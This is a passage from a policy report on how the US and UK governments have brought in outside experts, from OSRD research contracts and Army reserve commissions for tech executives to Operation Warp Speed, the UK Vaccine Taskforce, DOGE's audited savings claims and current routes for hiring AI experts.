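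Patents were harder to settle, because companies did not want to lose the rights to inventions in their main line of business. OSRD's usual clause let the contractor keep the patent and gave the government a free license to use the invention for defense. For most medical research and the early atomic work, a stricter clause let OSRD decide who owned the patent. Senator Harley Kilgore of West Virginia objected that the usual arrangement gave large companies private rights to research the public had paid for. He was right, but a company that expected to lose its patents would have had good reason to keep its best engineers on other work.

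The system could start very quickly. In September 1940 a British mission brought over the cavity magnetron, a device that made compact, accurate radar possible. By November Bush's committee had a laboratory running at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and in early January its physicists were picking up radar echoes from buildings across the Charles River. The laboratory eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. The government did not have to hire the physicists, match their salaries or find them offices.

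OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth about $536 million, according to the economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat. This was many times what the federal government had previously spent on outside research, but only about a quarter of what war production cost in January 1942.

Gross and Sampat measured the long-run effects in *America, Jump-Started* (2023). They compared patenting before and after the war in places and technologies where OSRD had funded many inventions with patenting where it had funded few. Patenting grew much faster where OSRD had invested heavily, and the gap lasted until at least the 1970s. These places also gained more high-technology companies and jobs, and American invention as a whole shifted toward the fields OSRD had funded.

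These findings show that the contracts built lasting expertise in the country, but not that they produced weapons faster than government laboratories would have. Most of the expertise stayed with the contractors. This worked well for the United States in electronics, where many firms and universities went on to compete, but it left the government buying knowledge it had paid to create.

OSRD also had conflicts of interest. The people able to judge which laboratories should get money were mostly scientists from those laboratories. Many served without federal pay and stayed on their employers' payrolls, much like dollar-a-year men. Bush's committee included the presidents of MIT (Karl Compton), Harvard (James Conant) and Bell Telephone Laboratories (Frank Jewett). MIT received more than a fifth of all the contract money, more than any other institution.

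Members normally stood aside when the committee considered their own institutions, and Stewart's office kept the scientists out of negotiations over terms. The ban on profit also reduced what an institution could gain, but MIT still gained staff, equipment and prestige. A member who abstained on his own university's contract left the decision to colleagues whose universities also wanted contracts. MIT was an obvious choice for radar on its merits, but with so few qualified institutions, it would be hard to distinguish favoritism from good judgment.

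Contracts are also unsuitable for rationing scarce materials, which the War Production Board (WPB) had to do itself. OSRD worked well partly because it was only buying inventions.

A modern version would be to sign contracts before anyone knows what the work will be. In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), the Institute for Law & AI recommends that agencies add crisis clauses to existing contracts and keep some experts on "zero-hour" retainers so they can start work at once. The institute warns that new contracts of this type take a long time to set up, and it doubts that contractors could fill every gap.

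### From General Knudsen to Detachment 201

A military commission makes an executive answer to the military instead of a company. In January 1942 William Knudsen became a lieutenant general, apparently the only civilian ever to enter the Army at that rank. He spent most of the next three years touring factories for the War Department to find out what was delaying production. He had already given up the General Motors presidency, so he was a full-time officer on Army pay. His rank probably helped too, since a plant commander would find a three-star general harder to ignore than a visiting businessman.

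David Sarnoff, president of the Radio Corporation of America, is a closer precedent for what the Army does today. He had held a reserve commission since the 1920s and stayed at the head of his company. In 1944 he went on active duty to organize radio communications for the invasion of France.

On June 13, 2025, the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit. It named the unit Detachment 201, after the code a web server sends when it has created something new. In U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025), the service described them as part-time senior advisers who would work on "targeted projects". They were:

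- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research leader who advised Thinking Machines Lab, an AI startup

*Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that the members must serve at least 112 hours a year, or 14 eight-hour days, and can work remotely. Even with the seven members it has had since June 2026, the unit's combined minimum is 784 hours a year, less than 40 percent of one full-time job. The members can offer useful advice in that time, but they could not run anything for the Army.

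According to the Army, the first four executives in Detachment 201 advised on data about munitions supply chains, investment in the military's own factories, autonomous systems and defenses against drones. Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, told DefenseScoop that they also helped plan how to place software developers in combat units such as the 4th Infantry Division. DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) also sets out the conflict-of-interest rules. The Army has not described the work in enough detail for outsiders to tell how much difference the four men made.

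An Army spokesman said in June 2026 that members must recuse themselves from any matter that affects their financial interests. They file a confidential financial disclosure form and take ethics training every year, and lawyers review each task before it begins. They may not take part in choosing suppliers. The supplier rule resembles Nelson's 1942 decision to leave military contracts with the armed services.

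These rules cover only what the officers do in uniform. In their civilian jobs, they can apparently still deal with the Pentagon for their companies, and early press coverage said they would. Their disclosures are also not public, unlike those Congress required from WOCs in 1955, so a competitor of Palantir cannot look up what Sankar has declared.

To show that the rules are strict, Miller told DefenseScoop that Sankar "cannot deal with any program AI, anything in his reserve capacity", but had been very helpful on managing the Army's talent. Sankar is one of the best-known people in the country for selling AI software to the military. If the Army keeps him away from AI programs, it avoids the most serious conflict of interest but gives up much of the expertise that made him worth commissioning.

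Critics immediately raised concerns about conflicts of interest. Dave Butler, an Army spokesman, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the service would try to prevent conflicts between the new officers and the companies they still worked for. He also defended the idea by citing history, in a remark that The Week's *Army commissions tech execs as officer recruits* repeats: "we used to do it in wartime, now we're doing it ahead of wartime". His argument is fair up to a point, but he could not use Nelson's main defense of the practice, which was the urgency of the war.

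A watchdog group called the unit an example of "handing the henhouse keys over to the fox", in a letter quoted by MeriTalk. The group noted that the Pentagon had already awarded Palantir and its subsidiaries more than $1 billion in contracts, and warned that the officers might use inside information to help their employers. The Democracy Defenders Fund, an ethics organization, urged the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. The critics did not produce a case in which an officer had steered business to a company. The risk of inside information is harder to control, because an executive will remember what he learned from a task even if a lawyer approved it.

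The law already lets agencies appoint part-time civilian experts, so it is also unclear why these advisers needed a uniform. Miller told DefenseScoop that the executives wanted to serve in uniform and that soldiers treat someone who wears one differently. He also stressed that the Army can deploy them. These are reasonable arguments for an adviser who spends time with troops, but they matter less for one who works remotely on supply-chain data.

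The program grew again on June 10, 2026, when the Army commissioned Dane Knecht, chief technology officer of the internet company Cloudflare; Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures; and Serkan Piantino, a co-founder of Facebook's AI research group. By then Weil had left OpenAI. The Army had also cut the time needed to commission a skilled civilian from more than 18 months to about six, according to its *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Six months is still far too long in an emergency that has already begun.

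Two days later the Navy announced its own innovation unit, which would commission technology leaders as officers (Ceder, 2026, *Navy to commission tech leaders as officers for Navy Innovation Unit*). In November Ben Kohlmann, the assistant secretary of the Navy for manpower and Reserve affairs, presented the unit as a way to bring more private-sector talent into the Navy Reserve (Harper, 2026, *Navy's new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*).

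### The executive reserve

Eisenhower set up the National Defense Executive Reserve in February 1956, under the same 1955 amendment that tightened the rules for WOCs. The executives who came in 1940 knew their industries but not the government, and the planners hoped the next group would know both.

A 1982 manual, reproduced in the National Archives' *Request for Records Disposition Authority*, describes how the reserve was supposed to work. Each agency with emergency duties could set up its own unit, supervised by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The agency drew up an organization chart for the emergency, described each extra job and assigned a reservist to it. Members could come from labor unions, universities and the professions as well as from business. They had to be U.S. citizens and get a security clearance of at least Secret level.

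Members signed up for three years and trained at least once a year, for which they were paid only their expenses. They promised to report for full-time work "without delay" if called, and their employers had to agree. But under the rules, members were also to inform the agency if they became unavailable, so an employer that badly needed someone in a crisis could probably keep that person with few consequences.

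An agency could activate its reservists only after the President declared a national emergency and authorized agency heads to call them up. The government expected to appoint most of them as special government employees (SGEs), so they could keep their company pay. An activated reservist could thus differ from a loaned executive only in having been vetted and trained by the government beforehand. The 130-day limit for SGEs would have been short for a real mobilization. People who started full-time at the WPB in January 1942 would have reached it by about the beginning of summer, before Nelson had finished cutting back civilian production.

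GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) found that few agencies took part in the reserve, membership was low, and recruiting varied from one agency to another. Most units did not train regularly, and the program had very little money. FEMA's central database of members was inaccurate and incomplete, a serious fault because the program consisted largely of that list. GAO credited FEMA with recent progress, including new regulations and work on a training plan. A few years later the reserve had about 2,300 members in 13 agencies.

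The executive reserve then faded away. By June 2025, GAO's *Defense Production Act* (2025) mentioned an executive reserve only as something the law allows agencies to create. Congress Docket's summary of one of the bills to revive it refers to an "unused" subsection of the old law.

No single decision seems to have ended the program, and its design probably explains much of the decline. Each agency had to pay for its unit from its own budget every year but would benefit only if war came. An official who cut the training budget would save money immediately, and nobody would notice the damage for years. The members had little reason to stay interested, since they were unpaid and seldom had anything to do. After the Cold War, the national mobilization the reserve was meant for seemed much less likely.

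Two bills in the House of Representatives would restart the reserve. The earlier one, H.R. 3561, would require units in the Departments of Commerce, Defense and Homeland Security. Only the President could activate them, after declaring a national emergency and finding that the public needed them. The Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, would have 270 days to write the rules, and the departments would have another 180 days to form their units. In peacetime, the units would help draw up a joint plan with industry for a problem such as a catastrophic cyberattack. That work could keep members more interested than an annual lecture would.

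H.R. 7688, which would renew and rewrite the whole Defense Production Act, would create a similar reserve in the same three departments. The bill allows 360 days to write the rules and another 180 to set up the units, so the reserve might not exist until about 18 months after the bill became law. Two useful differences from the old program are that members could receive pay, including for training, and that the law would protect their regular jobs while they were away.

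The bill leaves most of the difficult questions to the personnel office, including how much to pay members, how often to train them, how to handle conflicts of interest and whether to grant any security clearances in advance. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the bill does not define the "unique expertise" members should have. The bill's section on the reserve sets aside no money, although lack of money was one of the main faults GAO found in 1983. The reserve would expire with most of the Act in 2031 unless Congress renewed the Act, which it let lapse for several weeks in the fall of 2025.

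According to wtfvote.us' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the House Financial Services Committee approved H.R. 7688 by 41 votes to 0 on March 4, 2026, and sent it to the full House in April. In June the House Rules Committee (2026) received a draft amendment that would have put changes to the Act into the annual defense bill. By mid-August no senator had introduced a matching bill. Neither H.R. 7688 nor H.R. 3561 appears to have become law by the start of December 2026. The unanimous committee vote suggests that few people oppose the reserve, though few opposed the old one either.

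The Institute for Law & AI proposes a narrower list, a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear technical specialists from companies, universities and nonprofits before a crisis. They would train together regularly and serve short stints as SGEs, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. The institute suggests that the corps could sit in the White House, the Department of Energy, the Department of Homeland Security, or the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It considers the corps the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough by itself.

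The corps would avoid some of the old reserve's weaknesses. Someone who understands how a model can fail is easier to match to an emergency than a general "executive", and paid exercises would show which members still turn up. But AI expertise goes out of date much faster than expertise in steel did, so a three-year-old list could be nearly useless. Many of the best people are not U.S. citizens and could not get a clearance. The institute also expects that employers may resist lending experts in a crisis because they will need them too. The executive reserve had no good solution to that problem. Job protection helps employees who want to serve, but it does not make their employers more willing to let them go.

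### How they compare with a loaned executive

| Arrangement | Speed | Conflicts of interest | Knowledge the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaned executive | Days or weeks if vetting is light | Company pay and a job to return to, while holding a government post | Little, unless regular staff work beside the executive |
| Research contract | About two months from the magnetron's arrival to a working radar laboratory | Open on the contractor's side; hidden conflicts fall on whoever picks the contractor | Reports, devices and rights to use inventions; most of the skill stays outside |
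| Reserve commission | About six months to join; much less for someone already in the unit | Company job continues, with recusal and a ban on choosing suppliers | Some, if the officer returns every year |
| Standby list | Days or weeks in theory, after a year or more of preparation | Much the same as for a loaned executive, but with time to deal with them in advance | Some familiarity with the agency, held by people who work elsewhere |

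Borrowing executives therefore saves the most time when the government has prepared nothing. Most of the delay in the other arrangements comes from writing contracts, clearing people and checking their finances, all of which a government can do before an emergency. It may then be able to get a vetted expert within weeks. But it has to keep paying for the preparation in years without an emergency, which the United States did not manage to do with the executive reserve.

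For work that a laboratory can do on its own, contracts handle conflicts of interest better than borrowed executives do. A contractor is plainly working for its own benefit, and officials can test the device it delivers. Advice from an executive inside an agency is harder to check, whether he is a dollar-a-year man, a lieutenant colonel or an activated reservist. A commission gives the government more control over what he does on duty, but it does not change who pays most of his salary.

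None of the arrangements is very good at leaving knowledge behind. OSRD probably did best, because it required written reports and its radar scientists stayed on after the war to write 28 volumes on what they had learned. Bush wanted the agency to close, and it did at the end of 1947. The Navy and other agencies took over some of its contracts and needed scientists on staff to understand what they were buying.

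## How did borrowed executives perform in the pandemic and in DOGE?

Between 2020 and 2026 the United States and Britain brought outsiders into government for four well-known projects. The two vaccine programs, Operation Warp Speed and the UK Vaccine Taskforce, did well. The volunteers who looked for masks and gowns for the White House in spring 2020 achieved little. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House effort to cut spending, ended thousands of contracts and grants but never showed how it calculated most of the savings it claimed.

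### Operation Warp Speed

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed on May 15, 2020, to get COVID-19 vaccines to the public in months instead of years. Moncef Slaoui, a former research head at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), became its chief scientific adviser. Army General Gustave Perna co-led the program and ran supply and distribution.

Slaoui worked for $1, like a dollar-a-year man, but he held no government office. The health department engaged him through a private contractor called Advanced Decision Vectors, according to *Warren, Blumenthal, Jayapal Obtain and Release Troubling New Information* (2020), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. ProPublica reported that the department did this because Slaoui would not take the job if he had to follow the investment rules that apply to officials. Contractors are exempt from those rules, but they are not supposed to have as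 much authority as employees.

Slaoui's investments were substantial. He had been on the board of Moderna, one of the leading vaccine developers. In April 2020 the government gave Moderna roughly half a billion dollars, and its share price jumped. Thirteen days later the company awarded him options on 18,270 shares, on top of the 137,168 he had accumulated since 2018, as KFF Health News found in company filings. He was not yet working for the government, but he would soon help run a program that decided how much more Moderna received.

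He left Moderna's board, sold about $12 million of its stock and promised to donate to cancer research any gain in its value since the evening before his appointment. He kept about $10 million of GSK stock, which he called his retirement. WNYC's *After Months Of Questions, A Key Operation Warp Speed Adviser's Contract Emerges* reports that, under his contract, if the GSK shares rose by more than an index of drug companies, he would donate the difference to the National Institutes of Health.

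If GSK shares rose by 20 percent and the index by 12 percent, for example, Slaoui would give away $800,000 of his gain and keep the other $1.2 million. This removed most of his reason to want GSK to do better than its rivals. But nobody would make up the difference if GSK did worse than the index, so he still had a financial reason to want it not to fall behind.

That summer the government awarded GSK and its partner Sanofi $2.1 billion for their vaccine, and Salon (2020), among others, pointed to Slaoui's connection to GSK. The award is weak evidence of favoritism. Warp Speed backed several vaccines because nobody knew which would work, and the Sanofi-GSK vaccine fell behind and never received American authorization. Slaoui helped choose the candidates, but contracting staff in the health department and the Army placed the orders, much as the armed services did in 1942.

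The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 210 days after Warp Speed's launch, and Moderna's a week later. The program saved time by paying for large trials and factories before anyone knew the results. It was only partly responsible for the speed, because Pfizer paid for its own development and took only an advance order from the program, and Moderna had started testing its vaccine on people two months before Slaoui arrived.

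Oversight of Slaoui was poor. The consumer group Public Citizen and its allies argued in an ethics complaint that he should have been a special government employee (SGE), according to the group's *Vaccine Czar Should Be Subject to Conflict of Interest Code*. He would then have had to disclose his investments and, unless he got a waiver, stand aside from decisions affecting GSK. Slaoui told NPR (2020) that the health department's career ethics officers had found him in compliance. His contract took effect on May 18 but did not become public until late October, after the program had made its main choices. Craig Holman of Public Citizen complained in a GPB interview that the contract's short description of Slaoui's work didn't explain what he was doing.

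### The UK Vaccine Taskforce

The British government created its Vaccine Taskforce in April 2020 because it doubted that civil servants knew enough to secure vaccines quickly. The taskforce's first team knew little about the drug industry and had no close relationships with vaccine companies. On May 5 the health secretary asked Kate Bingham, a biotechnology venture capitalist, to lead a new version of the taskforce.

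Bingham accepted the next day, with conditions. The *First Witness Statement of Dame Catherine Bingham* (2025) lists them, including a direct line to the Prime Minister, a dedicated budget and a term of only six months. Her formal letter arrived on May 15. She was unpaid. There was no open competition for the post, and critics could easily find personal ties, since her husband was a Treasury minister and she had known Boris Johnson since university.

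In those ten days officials also examined her conflicts of interest. The health department reviewed her work with companies and funds, and the Cabinet Office approved the result. She left two outside positions but remained a managing partner of her firm, SV Health Investors. The firm agreed that none of its funds would invest in COVID-19 vaccine companies while she was in the post. A stock-market fund it managed also stopped buying or selling vaccine shares until a year after she left, although this could have cost its investors money. The British government therefore checked a busy investor in less than two weeks, which makes it harder to argue that Slaoui's unusual status was needed to move quickly.

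Criticism continued despite the restrictions. Pharmafile's *Head of UK vaccine taskforce grilled over government investment* (2020) reported that opposition politicians questioned a £49 million government investment in another of the firm's funds in November 2020. The promise about vaccine companies did not rule out such a deal. The article *Conflicts of interest among the UK government's covid-19 advisers*, in the medical journal BMJ, criticized the government for its lack of concern about the financial interests of the Taskforce's advisers.

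Bingham had less formal power than her title suggested. She set the strategy and recruited the industry experts. Nick Elliott, a former military man who had worked in defense procurement, ran the government side and made sure everything was legal. Another official, Madelaine McTernan, negotiated the contracts. Bingham told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) that her steering group only made recommendations and had no authority to spend money.

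Ministers made the large spending decisions and changed the approval process so they could decide quickly. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into preparations for potential COVID-19 vaccines* (2020), the business department's investment committee cut its review time from four weeks to between seven and nine days. A new panel of ministers from four departments then decided on anything above £150 million, so officials no longer had to take a proposal to each department in turn. The panel approved every vaccine contract. The Taskforce still had to write a full business case each time.

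The Taskforce had about 202 full-time-equivalent staff by December 2020, roughly 40 percent of them from outside the civil service. The business department kept a register of conflicts, which 38 people had signed. Bingham said that nobody on the Taskforce was involved with a COVID-19 vaccine company, but whether that is true depends on what counts as involvement.

Her deputy, Clive Dix, joined on secondment from C4X Discovery, a drug research company he chaired, which billed the government for three days a week although he worked full-time. Dix (2025), in *First Witness Statement of Clive James Dix PhD*, recalled that officials once sent him out of a discussion about Sanofi's vaccine because C4X had made a deal with Sanofi. He had declared the deal, it had nothing to do with vaccines, and he had led the technical assessment they were about to discuss. The officials were probably right to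 be careful, but their recusal rule excluded the person there who knew most about the subject.

Dix's team assessed the vaccines in stages:

1. Officials started with about 190 vaccines in development around the world.
2. They dropped any that could not start human trials in 2020, which left about 50.
3. They compared the likely immune response and the companies' ability to deliver, which left 23.
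4. The experts examined 12 of these first, including the trial data and the plans for manufacturing.

The experts' knowledge helped most when they disagreed with the government. Ministers and the Treasury supported a non-refundable contract, worth several hundred million pounds, for Moderna to deliver vaccines in September 2020. Dix refused to endorse it, despite considerable pressure, because he thought Moderna's supply chain was too immature to deliver before spring 2021. The government eventually ordered 7 million doses, which arrived that spring. His team also concluded in June 2020 that Imperial College London's vaccine was unlikely to succeed. Officials hired consultants to check this, and Dix says they took another six months to agree with him.

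By December 8, when vaccinations began, the government had signed five contracts for 267 million doses at an expected cost of £2.9 billion. It had paid £914 million of this before any regulator had approved a vaccine, and only one contract promised a full refund if the vaccine failed. That was a sensible gamble given what the pandemic was costing. All seven vaccines the Taskforce chose eventually won British approval.

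The auditors did find weaknesses. The Taskforce's reports did not score the vaccines on a common scale, which made its choices harder to compare. The people responsible for vaccinating the country had no regular senior representative on the Taskforce's program board until September. The government took until November to agree on the exact responsibilities of the official accountable for the Taskforce's performance.

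It is hard to say how much time the Taskforce saved. The nearest comparison is the European Union, where officials from the European Commission and national governments negotiated the purchases. The EU signed with Pfizer about a month after Britain did and began vaccinating on December 27, 19 days after Britain. But the British regulator, which was independent of the Taskforce, had approved the vaccine almost three weeks before the EU's regulator did, so the Taskforce's contribution was having doses ready to use.

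In her *Module 4 Chair's Statement* of April 2026, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry, credits the Taskforce along with decades of research, Britain's clinical trial system and the regulator's speed. She cites a study estimating that the vaccines saved almost 450,000 lives in England by March 2023. She wants the government to include such taskforces in its plans for the next pandemic.

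The arrangement worked less well after Bingham left. Dix took over as interim chair without pay, and officials offered him a letter of appointment that, in his view, limited him to chairing meetings. He wanted a direct line to a minister, as Bingham did. He also objected to a purchase of vaccines from India that he had no part in deciding, and he resigned in April 2021. Dix and Bingham had recommended a permanent vaccine agency, but the government did not create one. He now thinks Britain is less prepared than it was before COVID-19, partly because it canceled contracts and alienated manufacturers. He has an interest in defending his own work, but his complaint fits the experience of earlier borrowed executives, who took most of their knowledge with them when they left.

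### The White House supply volunteers

In March 2020, American hospitals were running out of masks, gloves and gowns. Jared Kushner, the President's son-in-law and adviser, recruited about a dozen volunteers from private equity, venture capital and consulting firms to help find more. Most were in their twenties and had little or no experience with medical equipment or government purchasing, according to The Week's summary of New York Times reporting. One of the volunteers said they worked more than 12 hours a day, seven days a week.

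The volunteers checked offers from possible suppliers and passed the best to FEMA, as HuffPost explained. They could not buy anything themselves. Few of these leads produced supplies, and nobody seems to have published a count of the masks and gowns they brought in.

The volunteers wrote to manufacturers and brokers from personal email accounts, so a factory owner had little reason to believe that the message came from the United States government. Three senior officials confirmed this to The Washington Post, whose story ran in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020). The volunteers also kept a spreadsheet called "VIP Update" for tips from the President's allies and gave these priority over more promising offers, according to the watchdog group American Oversight. A recusal rule would not have stopped this favoritism, because it did not involve the volunteers' own employers.

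Much of this became public because one volunteer sent an anonymous complaint to the House Oversight Committee on April 8, within weeks of joining. Whistleblower Network News later identified him as Max Kennedy Jr. and noted that he went on to work on the Democrats' 2020 election campaign. His campaign work is some reason for caution about his account, but administration officials had confirmed parts of it. Good Morning America quoted Kushner's defense that the government was acting very quickly and doing things it did not normally do.

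The House Committee on Oversight and Reform (2020) explained in a July memo that its staff had interviewed the large medical distributors because Congress had trouble getting information from the administration. The distributors said they had been asking for federal guidance week after week without getting it. In March 2021 the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2021) wrote that states and cities had been left to compete with one another for scarce supplies, and accused the previous administration of obstructing its inquiry for months. Democrats ran both panels and had a political interest in the subject, but the distributors had no obvious reason to invent their complaint.

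In 2020 the distributors already knew a lot about who could make masks and gowns, the kind of information that Baruch's commodity sections had collected in 1918. A few of the distributors' purchasing managers, given official email addresses, would probably have been more useful than a dozen hard-working financiers.

### Elon Musk and DOGE

President Trump created DOGE on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. Each agency had to set up a DOGE team to help it cut spending. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, became the public face of the effort. The White House classed him as an unpaid special government employee (SGE), a status limited to 130 days a year.

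Musk left at the end of May, about 130 days after he started. DOGE moved so fast that the time limit did little to restrain it. By April, DOGE had reported 92 percent of the grants and 65 percent of the contracts it would ever list as terminated.

As an SGE, Musk was subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law, which Slaoui had avoided. SpaceX holds federal contracts worth billions of dollars, and several agencies regulate his companies. The White House said that Musk would stand aside if he encountered a conflict, which left him to identify conflicts himself. It also kept his financial disclosure confidential, although Democrats in Congress wanted to see it. Outsiders therefore had no good way to check whether he was following the law. The 1955 rules for WOCs would have required him to publish a list of his financial interests.

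Musk's authority was equally unclear. In February 2025 the government told a federal court that he was only an adviser to the President, did not run DOGE and could not make government decisions. Two days later Trump said publicly that he had put Musk in charge of DOGE.

The Constitution requires the Senate to confirm officials who hold significant power of their own. In March a federal judge in Maryland ruled that Musk had probably exercised such power without confirmation when DOGE closed the headquarters of the US Agency for International Development. An appeals court suspended the ruling ten days later because it thought the government was likely to win. In June the Supreme Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records while a lawsuit over them continued. The same day, it told lower courts to narrow an order for DOGE's own records. These preliminary rulings gave agencies little guidance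 on how much power an unpaid adviser may have.

There were also problems with basic paperwork. Two DOGE staff members had access to the Treasury's payment systems in early 2025. A GAO audit found that one of them had never learned of, or agreed to, the rules on protecting data after leaving the job, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Duo Ducked Security Rules During Treasury Stint, GAO Finds*.

DOGE published its savings on a web page it called the Wall of Receipts. It claimed $215 billion in all, including $110 billion from contracts, grants and leases. In August 2026, GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) audited only the $110 billion.

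DOGE listed about 13,500 contracts as terminated. According to federal records, agencies had taken no action to terminate 2,503 of them, which accounted for $27.4 billion of the claimed savings. DOGE said it calculated the savings on each contract by taking the most the government might spend and subtracting what it had already committed. This method overstates savings because agencies often don't spend the maximum. DOGE also used it for only 27.5 percent of its contract savings. For grants, the auditors could not verify the method behind 96 percent of the savings.

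The auditors looked closely at 21 contracts in the defense and health departments. Agencies had taken back $77.8 million they had committed to these contracts. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on the same contracts, as the newsletter The Preamble points out, so agencies recovered about 1 percent of the claim. Roughly $50 million of the recovered money apparently came from a COVID-19 testing contract on which DOGE had claimed nothing. The sample is too small to represent the whole list, and agencies may avoid some future spending that these figures don't include.

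Two cases show how DOGE's savings figures went wrong. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion in savings for ending a contract for computer support at more than 700 military medical sites. After Defense officials explained what the work was for, DOGE agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claimed savings stayed on its page. The Air Force cut $28 million of work from a financial management contract, then extended the contract for six months and awarded the same company a new $27.4 million contract, without competition, to do the same work. A senior Air Force official warned that this approach can raise costs.

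A full account would also count the effects of the cuts. The Preamble notes that thousands of people lost their jobs and that researchers have linked cuts in foreign health programs to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths. Those estimates are uncertain, but even a small fraction of that many deaths would outweigh $77.8 million.

DOGE did not answer GAO's questions or comment on the report. GAO published it a month after DOGE's temporary organization closed.

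### What separated the successes from the failures

| | Operation Warp Speed | Supply volunteers | UK Vaccine Taskforce | DOGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Slaoui: contractor | Volunteers | Bingham: temporary adviser | Musk: SGE |
| Pay | $1 | None | None for Bingham; fees to Dix's company while he was deputy | None for Musk |
| Private holdings | Sold Moderna, kept GSK | Not public | Kept her firm, which stayed out of COVID-19 vaccine companies | Kept his companies; disclosure confidential |
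| Power | Helped choose vaccines | Passed leads to FEMA | Recommended vaccines to ministers | Advice on paper, disputed in practice |
| Time | 210 days from launch to first authorized vaccine | Complaint to Congress within weeks | 206 days from Bingham's start to first vaccination | Most terminations listed within about three months |
| Result | Two authorized vaccines by the end of 2020 | Few useful leads | Seven vaccines chosen, all later approved | Far less money recovered than claimed on the contracts GAO sampled |
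| Oversight | Contract public after five months | House inquiries with little cooperation | Audit during the work, then a public inquiry | GAO audit without DOGE's cooperation |

Nelson's old safeguard of leaving contracts to other people does not explain the difference, because government staff formally signed or ended the contracts in all four cases. The safeguard also does not improve an executive's advice. A narrow task was not enough either, since the volunteers had one of the narrowest and still struggled.

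Relevant knowledge probably mattered more. Slaoui and Dix had spent decades developing drugs and vaccines. The volunteers knew finance, and many of DOGE's staff were young software engineers who had never managed a federal contract. The people who understood those contracts were usually the career officials whose work DOGE was reviewing. When DOGE listened to these officials about the military medical sites, it avoided a serious mistake.

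The vaccine programs also gave experienced officials real work alongside the outsiders. Elliott and McTernan could turn Dix's recommendations into contracts that ministers were able to approve within days. Perna's officers knew how to move supplies across a continent. Dix thought the British officials were sometimes too suspicious of their industry colleagues, but he did not think this harmed the work.

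The efforts also differed in who judged the results. Slaoui and Bingham could not declare their vaccines a success, because independent regulators had to examine the trials first. DOGE calculated its own savings and published the figures before anyone had checked them. Savings are also harder to verify than a vaccine's effectiveness, so DOGE needed an outside check even more.

Legal status had no clear connection with performance. Slaoui worked under the weakest ethics rules of the three leaders and helped run a successful program, while Musk was subject to the criminal conflict-of-interest law. Bingham accepted much stricter terms than Slaoui and got vaccines to the public just as quickly, so a government should not conclude that weak rules help.

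We can't tell from four cases which of these differences mattered most, because the successful programs had expert leaders, capable officials, independent regulators and enormous budgets all at once. The two successes were also not fully independent, since both relied on many of the same companies and scientific advances. If the vaccines had failed in trials, people might now cite Slaoui and Bingham as examples of how not to borrow an executive. We can tell even less about the effect of pay, because none of the leaders took a normal government salary and there is no similar program run by salaried recruits for comparison.

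## How quickly can governments bring in AI experts today?

Hiring an outside AI expert into the American government usually takes three to six months, even through the routes meant to be quick, according to the Institute for Law & AI's study of surge capacity. The institute also found that security clearances often take longer. By comparison, the WPB hired the economist Levy in 1943 in at most six and a half weeks, and in 2020 Kate Bingham had her formal letter within ten days of agreeing to lead Britain's Vaccine Taskforce.

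LawAI's 2026 analysis *US Tech Force* estimates that ordinary federal hiring, in which an agency advertises a job and then rates and ranks every applicant, takes about 100 days. Routes meant to be faster skip the rating and ranking, but they often take no less time. The estimates for ordinary hiring and for these routes may not cover the same stages of the process. Even so, if rating and ranking were the main cause of delay, skipping them should save much more time.

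### The American routes

An agency can bring in an outside expert through three kinds of appointment or through a contract. The table summarizes the rules as the Institute for Law & AI describes them.

| Route | Who can come | Who pays | What they may not do | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment | Staff of universities, nonprofits and federally funded research centers, after at least 90 days there | The agency, the lender or both | Supervise federal employees | Usually 3 to 6 months, up to a year |
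| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025; an outside employer if the expert gives up federal pay | Do the regular staff's work, fill in during shortages, supervise, or make final policy decisions | Could be short, but internal reviews slow it down |
| Schedule A appointment | Almost anyone, though one version is only for university faculty | The agency | Depends on the version | Usually weeks or months |
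| Contract | Employees of any firm or organization that wins one | The agency, through the contractor | Make decisions for the government or direct its employees | Weeks under an existing contract; several months or more for a new one |

The IPA is the only one of these that Congress designed for lending staff. An agency can use it to borrow a professor, or an engineer from a research center such as MITRE, but nobody from a for-profit firm. That rules out public benefit corporations such as Anthropic. In 2025 the institute considered OpenAI, which had both nonprofit and for-profit parts, an unclear case. Independent researchers are also ineligible, because they have no employer to lend them.

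Agencies could probably still borrow useful staff from METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI models carry out long tasks, and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of models that might work against their users. The agency and the lender can divide the cost however they like, and a foundation can give the lender money to cover it. Congress passed the 1917 law to stop the Rockefeller Foundation and others from funding staff at the Bureau of Education in almost exactly this way.

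The agreements take most of the time. The lender has to prove that it is a nonprofit, and the agency can certify it only once there is a person to assign. Lawyers on both sides then negotiate who pays for what. The institute thinks this could take a few days for a single lender in a crisis, and two weeks or more if an agency were dealing with many lenders at once. The certification is permanent and other agencies can rely on it, so a second assignment from the same lender should go faster.

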